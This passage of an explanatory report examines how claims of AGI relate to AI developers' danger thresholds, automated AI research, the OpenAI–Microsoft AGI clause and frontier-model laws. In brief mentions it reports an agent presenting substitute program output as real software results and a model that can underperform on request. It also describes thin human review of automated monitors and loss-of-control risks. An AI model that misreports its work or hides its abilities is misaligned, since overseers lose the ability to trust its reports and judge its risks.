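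The trial gives a second reason why the general ability described in an AGI claim may not lead to harm. Even if a model knows as much as an expert, its user has to ask the right questions, recognise bad answers and carry out the work by hand.

### How a limited model crosses a threshold

The same gap can make a model look safer than it is if people expect a dangerous model to be good at everything. ChatGPT agent had many obvious weaknesses when OpenAI gave it High safeguards. On written questions about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. It failed a set of hard virology questions chosen by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested it for OpenAI. When it could not run a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the original software. In a simulated attack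 on an online shop's network, it could not reach the goal even with hints.

The agent was very good at finding and combining obscure research, though it clearly did not outperform people at most work. SecureBio picked ten extremely difficult questions that depended mainly on searching the literature, and the agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Two virologists found that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in one request, which gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models had.

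Other experts who tried the agent thought it would help graduate students and experienced researchers most. They expected that complete beginners would still need practical skills, and warned that the agent's errors could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. But OpenAI reasoned that a series of small improvements could add up to cross the threshold, and that its earlier models had already been very close to it. The agent therefore needed only a small improvement in one field to change its rating.

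Attackers can also tolerate more failure than employers can, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and can easily try again. Claude Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten attempts to take over the simulated company network. An office worker who failed at 70% of assigned jobs would not be considered competent, which is why Morris and colleagues make reliable performance a condition of AGI.

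This advantage disappears where failure has serious consequences. The AI Security Institute's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. In biology, a failed attempt can waste weeks of work and scarce materials.

A *true* statement that a model was AGI would be more informative, but it still would not establish whether the model met every danger threshold. A "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid matches the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. If those tasks included virology, the model would give a novice help comparable to a reasonably good virologist's, and it would be hard to argue that it fell short of High. However, the median security professional cannot find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, so a Competent AGI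 could remain below Critical in cybersecurity. Astra may be the opposite case, with Critical hacking skills but disputed general competence.

### How much should a claim change your mind?

We can use Bayes' theorem to measure how strong a claim is as evidence. The strength depends on how much more often people make the claim about models that have crossed a threshold than about models that haven't. The following numbers are invented.

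Suppose that 20 of every 100 frontier models have crossed a particular dangerous-capability threshold, and that executives call a model AGI half the time when it has crossed and a quarter of the time when it has not. They will then make the claim about 10 of the 20 dangerous models and 20 of the other 80. Since 10 of the 30 models with an AGI claim are dangerous, the claim raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 33%.

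Suppose a careful test flags 90% of the models that have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold and 10% of those that have not. If 20 models have crossed and 80 have not, the test flags 18 of the first group and 8 of the second, so a flagged model has a 69% chance of having crossed.

The table adds a precautionary rating, again with invented rates. In this example, the developer applies safeguards to 95% of the models that have crossed the threshold. It also applies them to 40% of the models that have not, because it acts whenever it has doubts.

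| Evidence | Dangerous models flagged (of 20) | Other models flagged (of 80) | Chance that a flagged model has crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI claim | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| Careful test | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Precautionary rating | 19 | 32 | 37% |

On these numbers, a precautionary rating is hardly better evidence of capability than an AGI claim. It is far more useful as a policy, because it leads the developer to protect 19 of the 20 dangerous models, whereas an AGI claim leads the developer to protect none. It is therefore worth checking the system card to see which kind of rating a model has received.

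The absence of an AGI claim is even weaker evidence of safety than a claim is of danger. It lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 14%. A negative result on the careful test lowers it to about 3%, provided that the model performed as well as it could. Astra could hide its abilities when told to, so the real reduction may be smaller.

If executives make AGI claims equally often about models that have crossed a threshold and models that have not, such a claim is no evidence that a model has crossed it, however sincere the executive is. The true rates are unknown and can't be estimated from the dated record. Estimating the rate for models that have *not* crossed a threshold would require a good number of them. OpenAI has treated its recent models as High in biology since the summer of 2025, so it provides almost none for that threshold.

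An AGI claim may also be based on evidence you already have. If the claim and the careful test in the example were independent, a model with both would have an 82% chance of having crossed the threshold. But if an executive claims AGI partly because of the test results, the claim adds less evidence and the chance is lower. Brockman spoke two days after OpenAI published Astra's Critical rating, so his remark gave outsiders little further reason to think the model dangerous.

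## Is automated AI research where AGI and the danger thresholds meet?

Automated AI research is the dangerous capability closest to AGI, because a model capable of it could help build a successor with the abilities it lacks. Learning to design pathogens, by contrast, would not make a model better at law or engineering. Some people now treat automated AI research and AGI as nearly the same thing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that people have cited recursive self-improvement as a key indicator of AGI. When OpenAI published two pieces about it in September 2026, Willison wrote the same day, "I think it's their new AGI."

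The main danger is that people could lose control of AI systems. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might make this more likely. If a system builds its own successor, any fault in how people secure, monitor or train the first system could carry over to the next.

### What counts as crossing the threshold

OpenAI calls this category "AI Self-improvement". In 2025, OpenAI separated it from a broader category for autonomous models because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities could be hard to track and impossible to undo.

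A model reaches High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches Critical if it either is "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

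OpenAI's example of a sped-up generation is going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. That implies a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If OpenAI kept up the faster pace, it would complete four generations in 16 weeks instead of 80. Staff would have four months to find and fix the safety problems from a year and a half's progress. OpenAI says it worries that its current oversight would be inadequate.

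A High rating in biology or cybersecurity requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before release, but a High rating here requires only tighter security. OpenAI treats a High rating here as a milestone by which its investments in safety should be well advanced. In all three categories, a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development.

A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the Critical threshold comes too late and that nobody can measure it. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how long "several months" is. The timing is a worse problem than the vagueness, because OpenAI could confirm the fivefold pace in the example above only after the 80 weeks' worth of progress had already happened.

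The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person two months. This would give an earlier warning and take the decision away from the company. But it would be slow and expensive for testers to assemble a large set of two-month tasks and establish how long people take to do them.

Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. In OpenAI's example, that would cut the time per model generation from 20 weeks to ten. The lower bar gives more warning, but it is hard to check that AI caused the speedup, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring better people. An assessor therefore has to estimate how fast the company would have gone without its own models.

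### An intern, but not yet an engineer

OpenAI has not announced a High rating for any model in self-improvement. In April 2025, it found that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it judged under version 2, were below High in all three categories. Later models reached the High threshold for biology and cybersecurity, but OpenAI still rated Astra below High for self-improvement.

Three days after releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

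The two statements are compatible, since an intern does less than a mid-career engineer. But they are closer to conflicting than they look, because the High threshold is about the effect on OpenAI's researchers. Three workdays of agent time for every human workday could in principle help a researcher as much as one good engineer. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, however, that the figure does not show how many researchers the agents could replace.

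OpenAI's data on the agents' success rates are more useful. An AI classifier estimated how long a person would need for each task that researchers had given to agents, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI adds that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so they probably need even more on the multi-day tasks in the definition of an intern.

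An intervention could be anything from a one-word approval to rescuing the task, and the published share does not distinguish between them. The classifier may also make mistakes, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be the more exploratory ones.

OpenAI's other measures have similar weaknesses. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown greatly. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one support team stopped holding office hours. These changes are decent evidence that agents are good at fixing broken infrastructure, but little evidence about whether they have good ideas. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

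Outsiders cannot easily check the rating. According to the forum post, self-improvement was the only tracked category without external evaluators in the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model. Astra can also underperform on request, which makes its self-improvement rating less reliable.

### How much of its research Claude "leads"

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of the company's work that AI does. Epoch AI, a research group, developed the index's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

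By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and its own models rated the work. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, or mistake a confident write-up for finished work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than it would the steep rise since February. But the bias may not have been constant, because the rating models may have changed along with the models doing the work.

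Even a perfectly accurate index would measure how much work researchers delegate to Claude, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude leads the quarter of the work that is routine, but researchers still wait as long for the same experiments to finish, the next model arrives no sooner.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The best evidence on speed is METR's outside assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

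METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The Indian Express reports that the models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

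Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. Suppose the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused two-thirds of the increase. AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.6, less than a doubling. At the top of METR's interval, the same share would give 2.2, more than a doubling. Anthropic also requires the doubling to last, and a year of data that includes several very recent models isn't enough to establish that.

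People at METR have leaned towards thinking that Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR is more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

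Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Six weeks earlier, according to thezvi, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more but did not claim a doubling. A later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher because it includes more of Anthropic's unreleased models. Based on public models alone, thezvi concedes, someone could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Outsiders who track only released models could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

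There are good reasons to be cautious about the 1.9 figure. The index measures progress on well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than open-ended research and perhaps easier to train for. METR's staff disagreed with each other about parts of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

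Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a real problem with measuring the danger in public, but his position is also convenient for a company about to list its shares. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say by how much, and he promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

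### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

These answers came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and METR itself considers such answers unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. It concluded that the survey did not adequately support Anthropic's case.

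Even if the 12 is right, the company as a whole may be moving only about twice as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain. Suppose a research project used to last 100 days, and agents now do half of it 12 times as fast. That half takes about four days, but the other half still takes 50. The project lasts 54 days, so the overall speed-up is 1.85. Infinitely fast agents would raise it only to 2. To reach OpenAI's fivefold pace with the same agents, the company would have to hand them about 87 of the original 100 days' work.

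What is in the slow half differs between companies, and it changes over time. There are at least three candidates.

As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human code review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Companies can have AI do the reviewing too, but that weakens oversight somewhat.

An experiment that needs thousands of chips for a week still needs them when an AI agent designs it. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other constraints ease. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class training fell by 59% in a week, but researchers used enough additional chips for other models to offset about 85% of the drop. They evidently already had many experiments waiting for chips.

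Research requires judgement about which problems matter and when an approach has failed. Anthropic regards this judgement as the remaining human advantage, but the advantage may be shrinking. gentic.news reports that in an Anthropic test, the company's best model picked a better next step in a research session than the human did 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. However, picking the next step is much easier than picking the project, because a person has already decided what the session is for.

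METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck serious enough to stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. According to McCandlish, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, which suggests that judgement still limits the pace.

### Is this the measurable core of AGI?

Much of the fear about AGI is that AI will change faster than anyone can control it. That risk depends on the speed of AI research and hardly at all on whether a model can also do other work, such as accounting. On this view, the self-improvement threshold makes the frightening part of AGI measurable by specifying a baseline, a number and a duration. METR's work supports this argument because it shows that an outside group can produce an estimate with error bars, which nobody has done for a claim of AGI.

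This threshold also affects every other threshold. A model with modest biology skills could help build one with dangerous skills, and faster research leaves less time to test models in between. For this reason, on the same weekend that OpenAI described its research intern, its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

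Human oversight is already thin at Anthropic's scale. AI systems do nearly all the checking of other AI systems, though their reviews may be excellent. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged.

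The opposing view is that AI research is one occupation among thousands, and an unusually convenient one for AI. Much of the work is code, the results are numerical, and failed experiments harm nobody. An AI that succeeds at it may not succeed at nursing, negotiation or running a factory. The threshold also measures a whole company, including its chips. The same model might barely change the pace of research at a laboratory with a tenth of the chips, although it would be just as intelligent.

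The first view is more accurate about the danger, and the second about what AGI means. Research skill could lead to AGI, but either can occur without the other.

A model that matches the median skilled adult at nearly all desk work would be a "Competent AGI" on Google DeepMind's grid. It would probably reach the High threshold, because it could act as an engineering assistant to every researcher. But it could still fall short of Critical, because a median researcher is not superhuman, and thousands of copies would compete for the same chips, so progress might not come close to five times the 2024 pace.

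A system could be brilliant at designing and running training experiments but unable to interpret a photograph, draft a contract or remember last week's client. If it kept OpenAI's research going at five times the old pace, it would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, but by most definitions it would not be AGI. That situation might not last long, since the system could soon help build a more general successor. In its May review, METR identified a related gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it.

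The events of autumn 2026 roughly fit both patterns. OpenAI's president linked Astra to the arrival of AGI, although the company itself rated the model below even High for self-improvement. Two months later, a METR researcher concluded that Anthropic had crossed its acceleration threshold with the help of unreleased models, which nobody had announced as AGI.

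## What contracts and laws depend on the word AGI?

From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft could have lost valuable rights if OpenAI had decided that it had built AGI. OpenAI never made that decision, and the companies have since rewritten their agreement so that payments between them no longer depend on it. Legislators writing rules for frontier models have mostly avoided the term AGI.

### How AGI entered and left the Microsoft agreement

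*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and OpenAI announced that it would pay for computing power by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, it defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is almost the same wording as in OpenAI's charter.

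OpenAI's non-profit board had the final say on when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, according to OpenAI's website (described in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*). This was meant to let a charity withhold the most powerful technology from a commercial partner. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI so loosely that the board would have had wide discretion over a decision that benefited OpenAI.

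In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. Microsoft alone was entitled to $92 billion at the time. The Information first reported that the total for the earliest investors was about $100 billion, a figure also given in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

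OpenAI had to show that its AI was capable of earning the money, not that it had already done so, using a method Microsoft had approved. The approval requirement gave Microsoft some protection against a premature decision, but a profit forecast depends on prices, competitors and chip supply as well as on what the AI can do. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

The agreement also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder. Enforcing that ban would also have required the companies to agree on when Microsoft had built AGI.

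By 2025 the arrangement had reportedly caused tension. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's power to declare AGI as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would use that power too early. On October 28, 2025, the companies announced new terms as part of a restructuring that gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company. The new terms required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). In the announcement, the companies did not give a definition for the panel to apply or explain who would choose its members.

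The new terms also reduced what depended on the panel. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. If the panel verified AGI, three things would end:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company through which developers could connect to OpenAI's models
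- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030

These terms were in force when Altman told Forbes in early 2026 that OpenAI had basically built AGI, which is why Nadella replied that neither of them could declare it. On February 27, the companies confirmed in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contract still had the same definition of AGI and the same process for determining whether it had been achieved.

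Two months later they announced another amendment. From April 27, 2026, OpenAI's payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence would last until 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft (2026) published the same terms, and neither announcement uses the word AGI.

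Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The announcement alone does not quite prove this, because it summarizes a contract and leaves out what happened to the panel and to Microsoft's access to research methods. Brockman later gave better evidence, telling reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore" (Axios, quoted in Tech Trenches).

### What a declaration would have been worth

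The table shows what each side would have gained or lost if OpenAI had reached AGI under each set of terms. The 2023 row relies on press reports because the companies did not announce that test.

| Terms | Who would decide | Effect for OpenAI | Effect for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's non-profit board | Keeps its AGI technology out of the licence | No rights to AGI |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves | Freed from Microsoft's exclusive rights | Loses exclusivity |
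| October 2025 | OpenAI declares, and an expert panel verifies | Stops sharing revenue; free to license more widely | Loses the payments, exclusivity and research access; keeps models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | None announced | None announced; payments continue through 2030, up to the cap |

OpenAI owed Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion. If the share applied to all of it, an AGI declaration verified under the October 2025 terms would have saved OpenAI about $8 billion a year. Microsoft would have lost the same amount in payments, but as a large shareholder it would have recovered part of the loss because OpenAI would have been more profitable.

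The April amendment changed two terms that had previously depended on AGI. It released OpenAI from exclusivity without requiring it to declare AGI. It also ensured that such a declaration could no longer stop payments to Microsoft, although Microsoft accepted a cap on them.

Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era on September 3, 129 days after the amendment. Tech Trenches, which counts the days, describes them as "a sequence, not a motive", and the evidence doesn't show that the amendment prompted his remark. Removing the clause did make it safer for an OpenAI executive to talk about AGI, because nobody could use the remark in a dispute over payments. But the clause had not prevented such talk, since Altman made a similar claim while it was still in force.

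AGI still has a legal role inside OpenAI, though a weaker one. The for-profit company is a public benefit corporation, which must advance its stated mission as well as consider its shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company's directors therefore have a duty that refers to AGI, but no particular right or payment begins or ends when AGI arrives. *Our structure* no longer includes the sentence that excluded AGI from Microsoft's licences.

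### The promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with too little time for safety. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

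The promise is part of the charter and appears to stand. In April 2026 Willison found that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019, and Tech Trenches noted after Astra's launch that the charter's definition of AGI was still in place. Neither source discusses the promise itself.

It is much harder to say when OpenAI would have to keep this promise. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would beat people at almost everything by 2027. If OpenAI had believed that Anthropic would probably build such a system, and had considered Anthropic a safety-conscious project, the charter's suggested trigger would have been met. The two companies went on competing. The charter leaves these judgements to OpenAI, which could reply that it never accepted the forecast, or that it was at least as close to AGI as Anthropic.

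Brockman's personal view would remove the obligation, because the promise applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. A company that believes it has already reached AGI would never have to assist a competitor. This is an odd result for a commitment meant to slow a race, since each company has an incentive to think it is ahead.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In February 2024 he sued in a California state court, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding promises. His *Complaint* (2024) alleged that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

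He based this mainly on exam results, since GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school applicants. He also quoted Microsoft researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. The word "incomplete" considerably weakened that quotation as support for his claim. Exams also cover only a small part of paid work, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 27% on their ten-ability scale.

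Musk had a stronger argument about who would decide. OpenAI's board had the power to determine when the company had reached AGI, but most of its members left after the board fired Altman in November 2023 and he returned. Musk alleged that Altman had chosen their replacements with Microsoft's approval, and that the new members lacked the expertise and independence to make the decision. The expert panel introduced in October 2025 addressed much the same weakness, but it protected Microsoft from OpenAI declaring AGI too early, while Musk feared that OpenAI would never declare it.

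Musk then sued in federal court, asking the judge to cancel Microsoft's licence or, if it was valid, to declare that GPT-4, two later versions and OpenAI's "next generation" models were AGI. OpenAI and the other defendants denied that the models were AGI, as the extract in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) records. A ruling for Musk could have taken GPT-4 away from Microsoft after it had built the model into its Office software. To declare the models AGI, the judge would have had to apply a definition that AI researchers dispute and rule on future models that nobody had tested.

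She never had to, because the 21 claims in Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) do not include the request. On the eve of trial he also dropped his fraud claims, leaving only breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment from the 26 claims in an earlier version of the case (Fortune, 2026). Musk wanted as much as $134 billion in damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. Jury selection was due to start on April 27, the day OpenAI and Microsoft announced their amendment.

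AGI was still central to the mission that Musk accused OpenAI of betraying. The Information described it as "ever-present in the trial", although the lawyers seldom discussed it directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". She also stopped both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI. ABC News reported that she told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence."

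On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Fortune, 2026). Musk promised to appeal, complaining that he had lost on "a calendar technicality" (PBS). The case therefore produced no ruling on what AGI means or whether any model qualifies.

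### What the laws measure instead

Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it, the models would be subject to limits on computing power, which engineers could check. Legislators have also relied on computing power as a measure.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, though the developer can argue otherwise. The European Commission can also add a model below this threshold to the group, on grounds that include its capabilities and its number of users.

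California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach.

| Law | What brings a developer within it | The harm it addresses | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
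| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | "Systemic risk" from the most capable models | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on new models and on incidents |
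| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar limits on computing power and revenue | Similar | Similar, with most incidents reported within 72 hours |

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European computing threshold but below the Californian one.

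A developer can estimate the computing power used in training before training starts, when it cannot yet test the model for AGI or even for hacking skill. But computing power is a crude guide to danger, because the training total does not reflect later improvements to a model's harness, such as Nvidia's for Claude Opus 5, or which dangerous fields the developer avoided in training.

The laws therefore use computing power mainly to select which developers must look for dangers, and describe the dangers separately. California's law lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a model that carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's or user's control. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: the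 same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers that sign it must define risk levels for their own models, much as OpenAI and Anthropic already did in their safety frameworks.

Whether any of these laws applies to a model doesn't depend on whether someone calls it AGI. The AI Act's closest equivalent is its definition of a general-purpose model, which must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This resembles some definitions of AGI, but it doesn't require a model to match human performance, and ordinary chatbots meet it.

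California's law gives written thresholds more legal weight than executives' statements about AGI. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Falsely claiming that Astra had not reached a dangerous level of capability could break that rule, but falsely claiming that it was AGI probably would not, unless the claim also misled people about catastrophic risk.

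The weakness is that each developer writes much of the standard it must meet. A company can easily comply with a framework that commits it to little, and a court would find vague terms such as "hardened" as hard to apply as any other reader would.

### Official texts that use the words

Some government documents mention AGI or superintelligence. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. This makes AGI a subject for military planning, but it gives an AI developer no new duty when its president announces that AGI has arrived.

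On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face political embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

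Four days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reported. The two governments can hold talks under different names, but if a treaty restricted superintelligence, each side would need to know which systems it covered.

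A broad word does less harm in these texts than in the Microsoft agreement, because no payment depends on its meaning. It can even help bring in people who would not attend talks about 10^26 operations. It would cause problems if legislators later copied it into a binding rule. OpenAI and Microsoft had lawyers, money and a shared interest in making their clause work, but they still moved from a definition based on work to one based on profit, then to a panel, and finally stopped tying payments to AGI.

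### What governments could do about Astra

Government approval had little to do with either the AGI claim or the Critical rating for Astra. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, points out that the review was voluntary and that the framework behind it expressly does not require preclearance, which is permission a company must get before releasing a product.

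Officials could examine Astra before its public release and tell OpenAI about any problems, which is valuable when a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. But the review gave them no power to block the release. Brockman's account leaves out how demanding the review was. "Nothing to change" could mean officials tested the safeguards thoroughly and found them sound, or that they had too little time or access to find a weakness.

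The EU has the opposite arrangement, with strong powers that begin late. According to Constantin, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

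Even before release, European law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing limit, and to assess and reduce its risks. But the Commission does not have to approve the result. For a model like Astra, the gap between release and evaluation could matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only a short time to find and use a flaw, and recalling the model afterwards would not undo a break-in.

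California's law applied to Astra too, and required OpenAI to publish information about the model's risks and safeguards by the time it was released. It does not require a licence either. OpenAI's own decisions delayed Astra in August 2026 and kept its strongest cyber tools from most customers in September.

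## How does loose talk of AGI affect policy and risk assessment?

Officials hear claims about AGI even where no statute uses the term. Critics fear that governments will treat company forecasts as evidence, dismiss real dangers when AGI fails to arrive, wait for one dramatic moment before acting, or race rivals to reach AGI. A documented episode or a published argument supports each fear, but these sources show what people said and seldom show whether a government would have acted differently without the term.

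### A forecast in a budget speech

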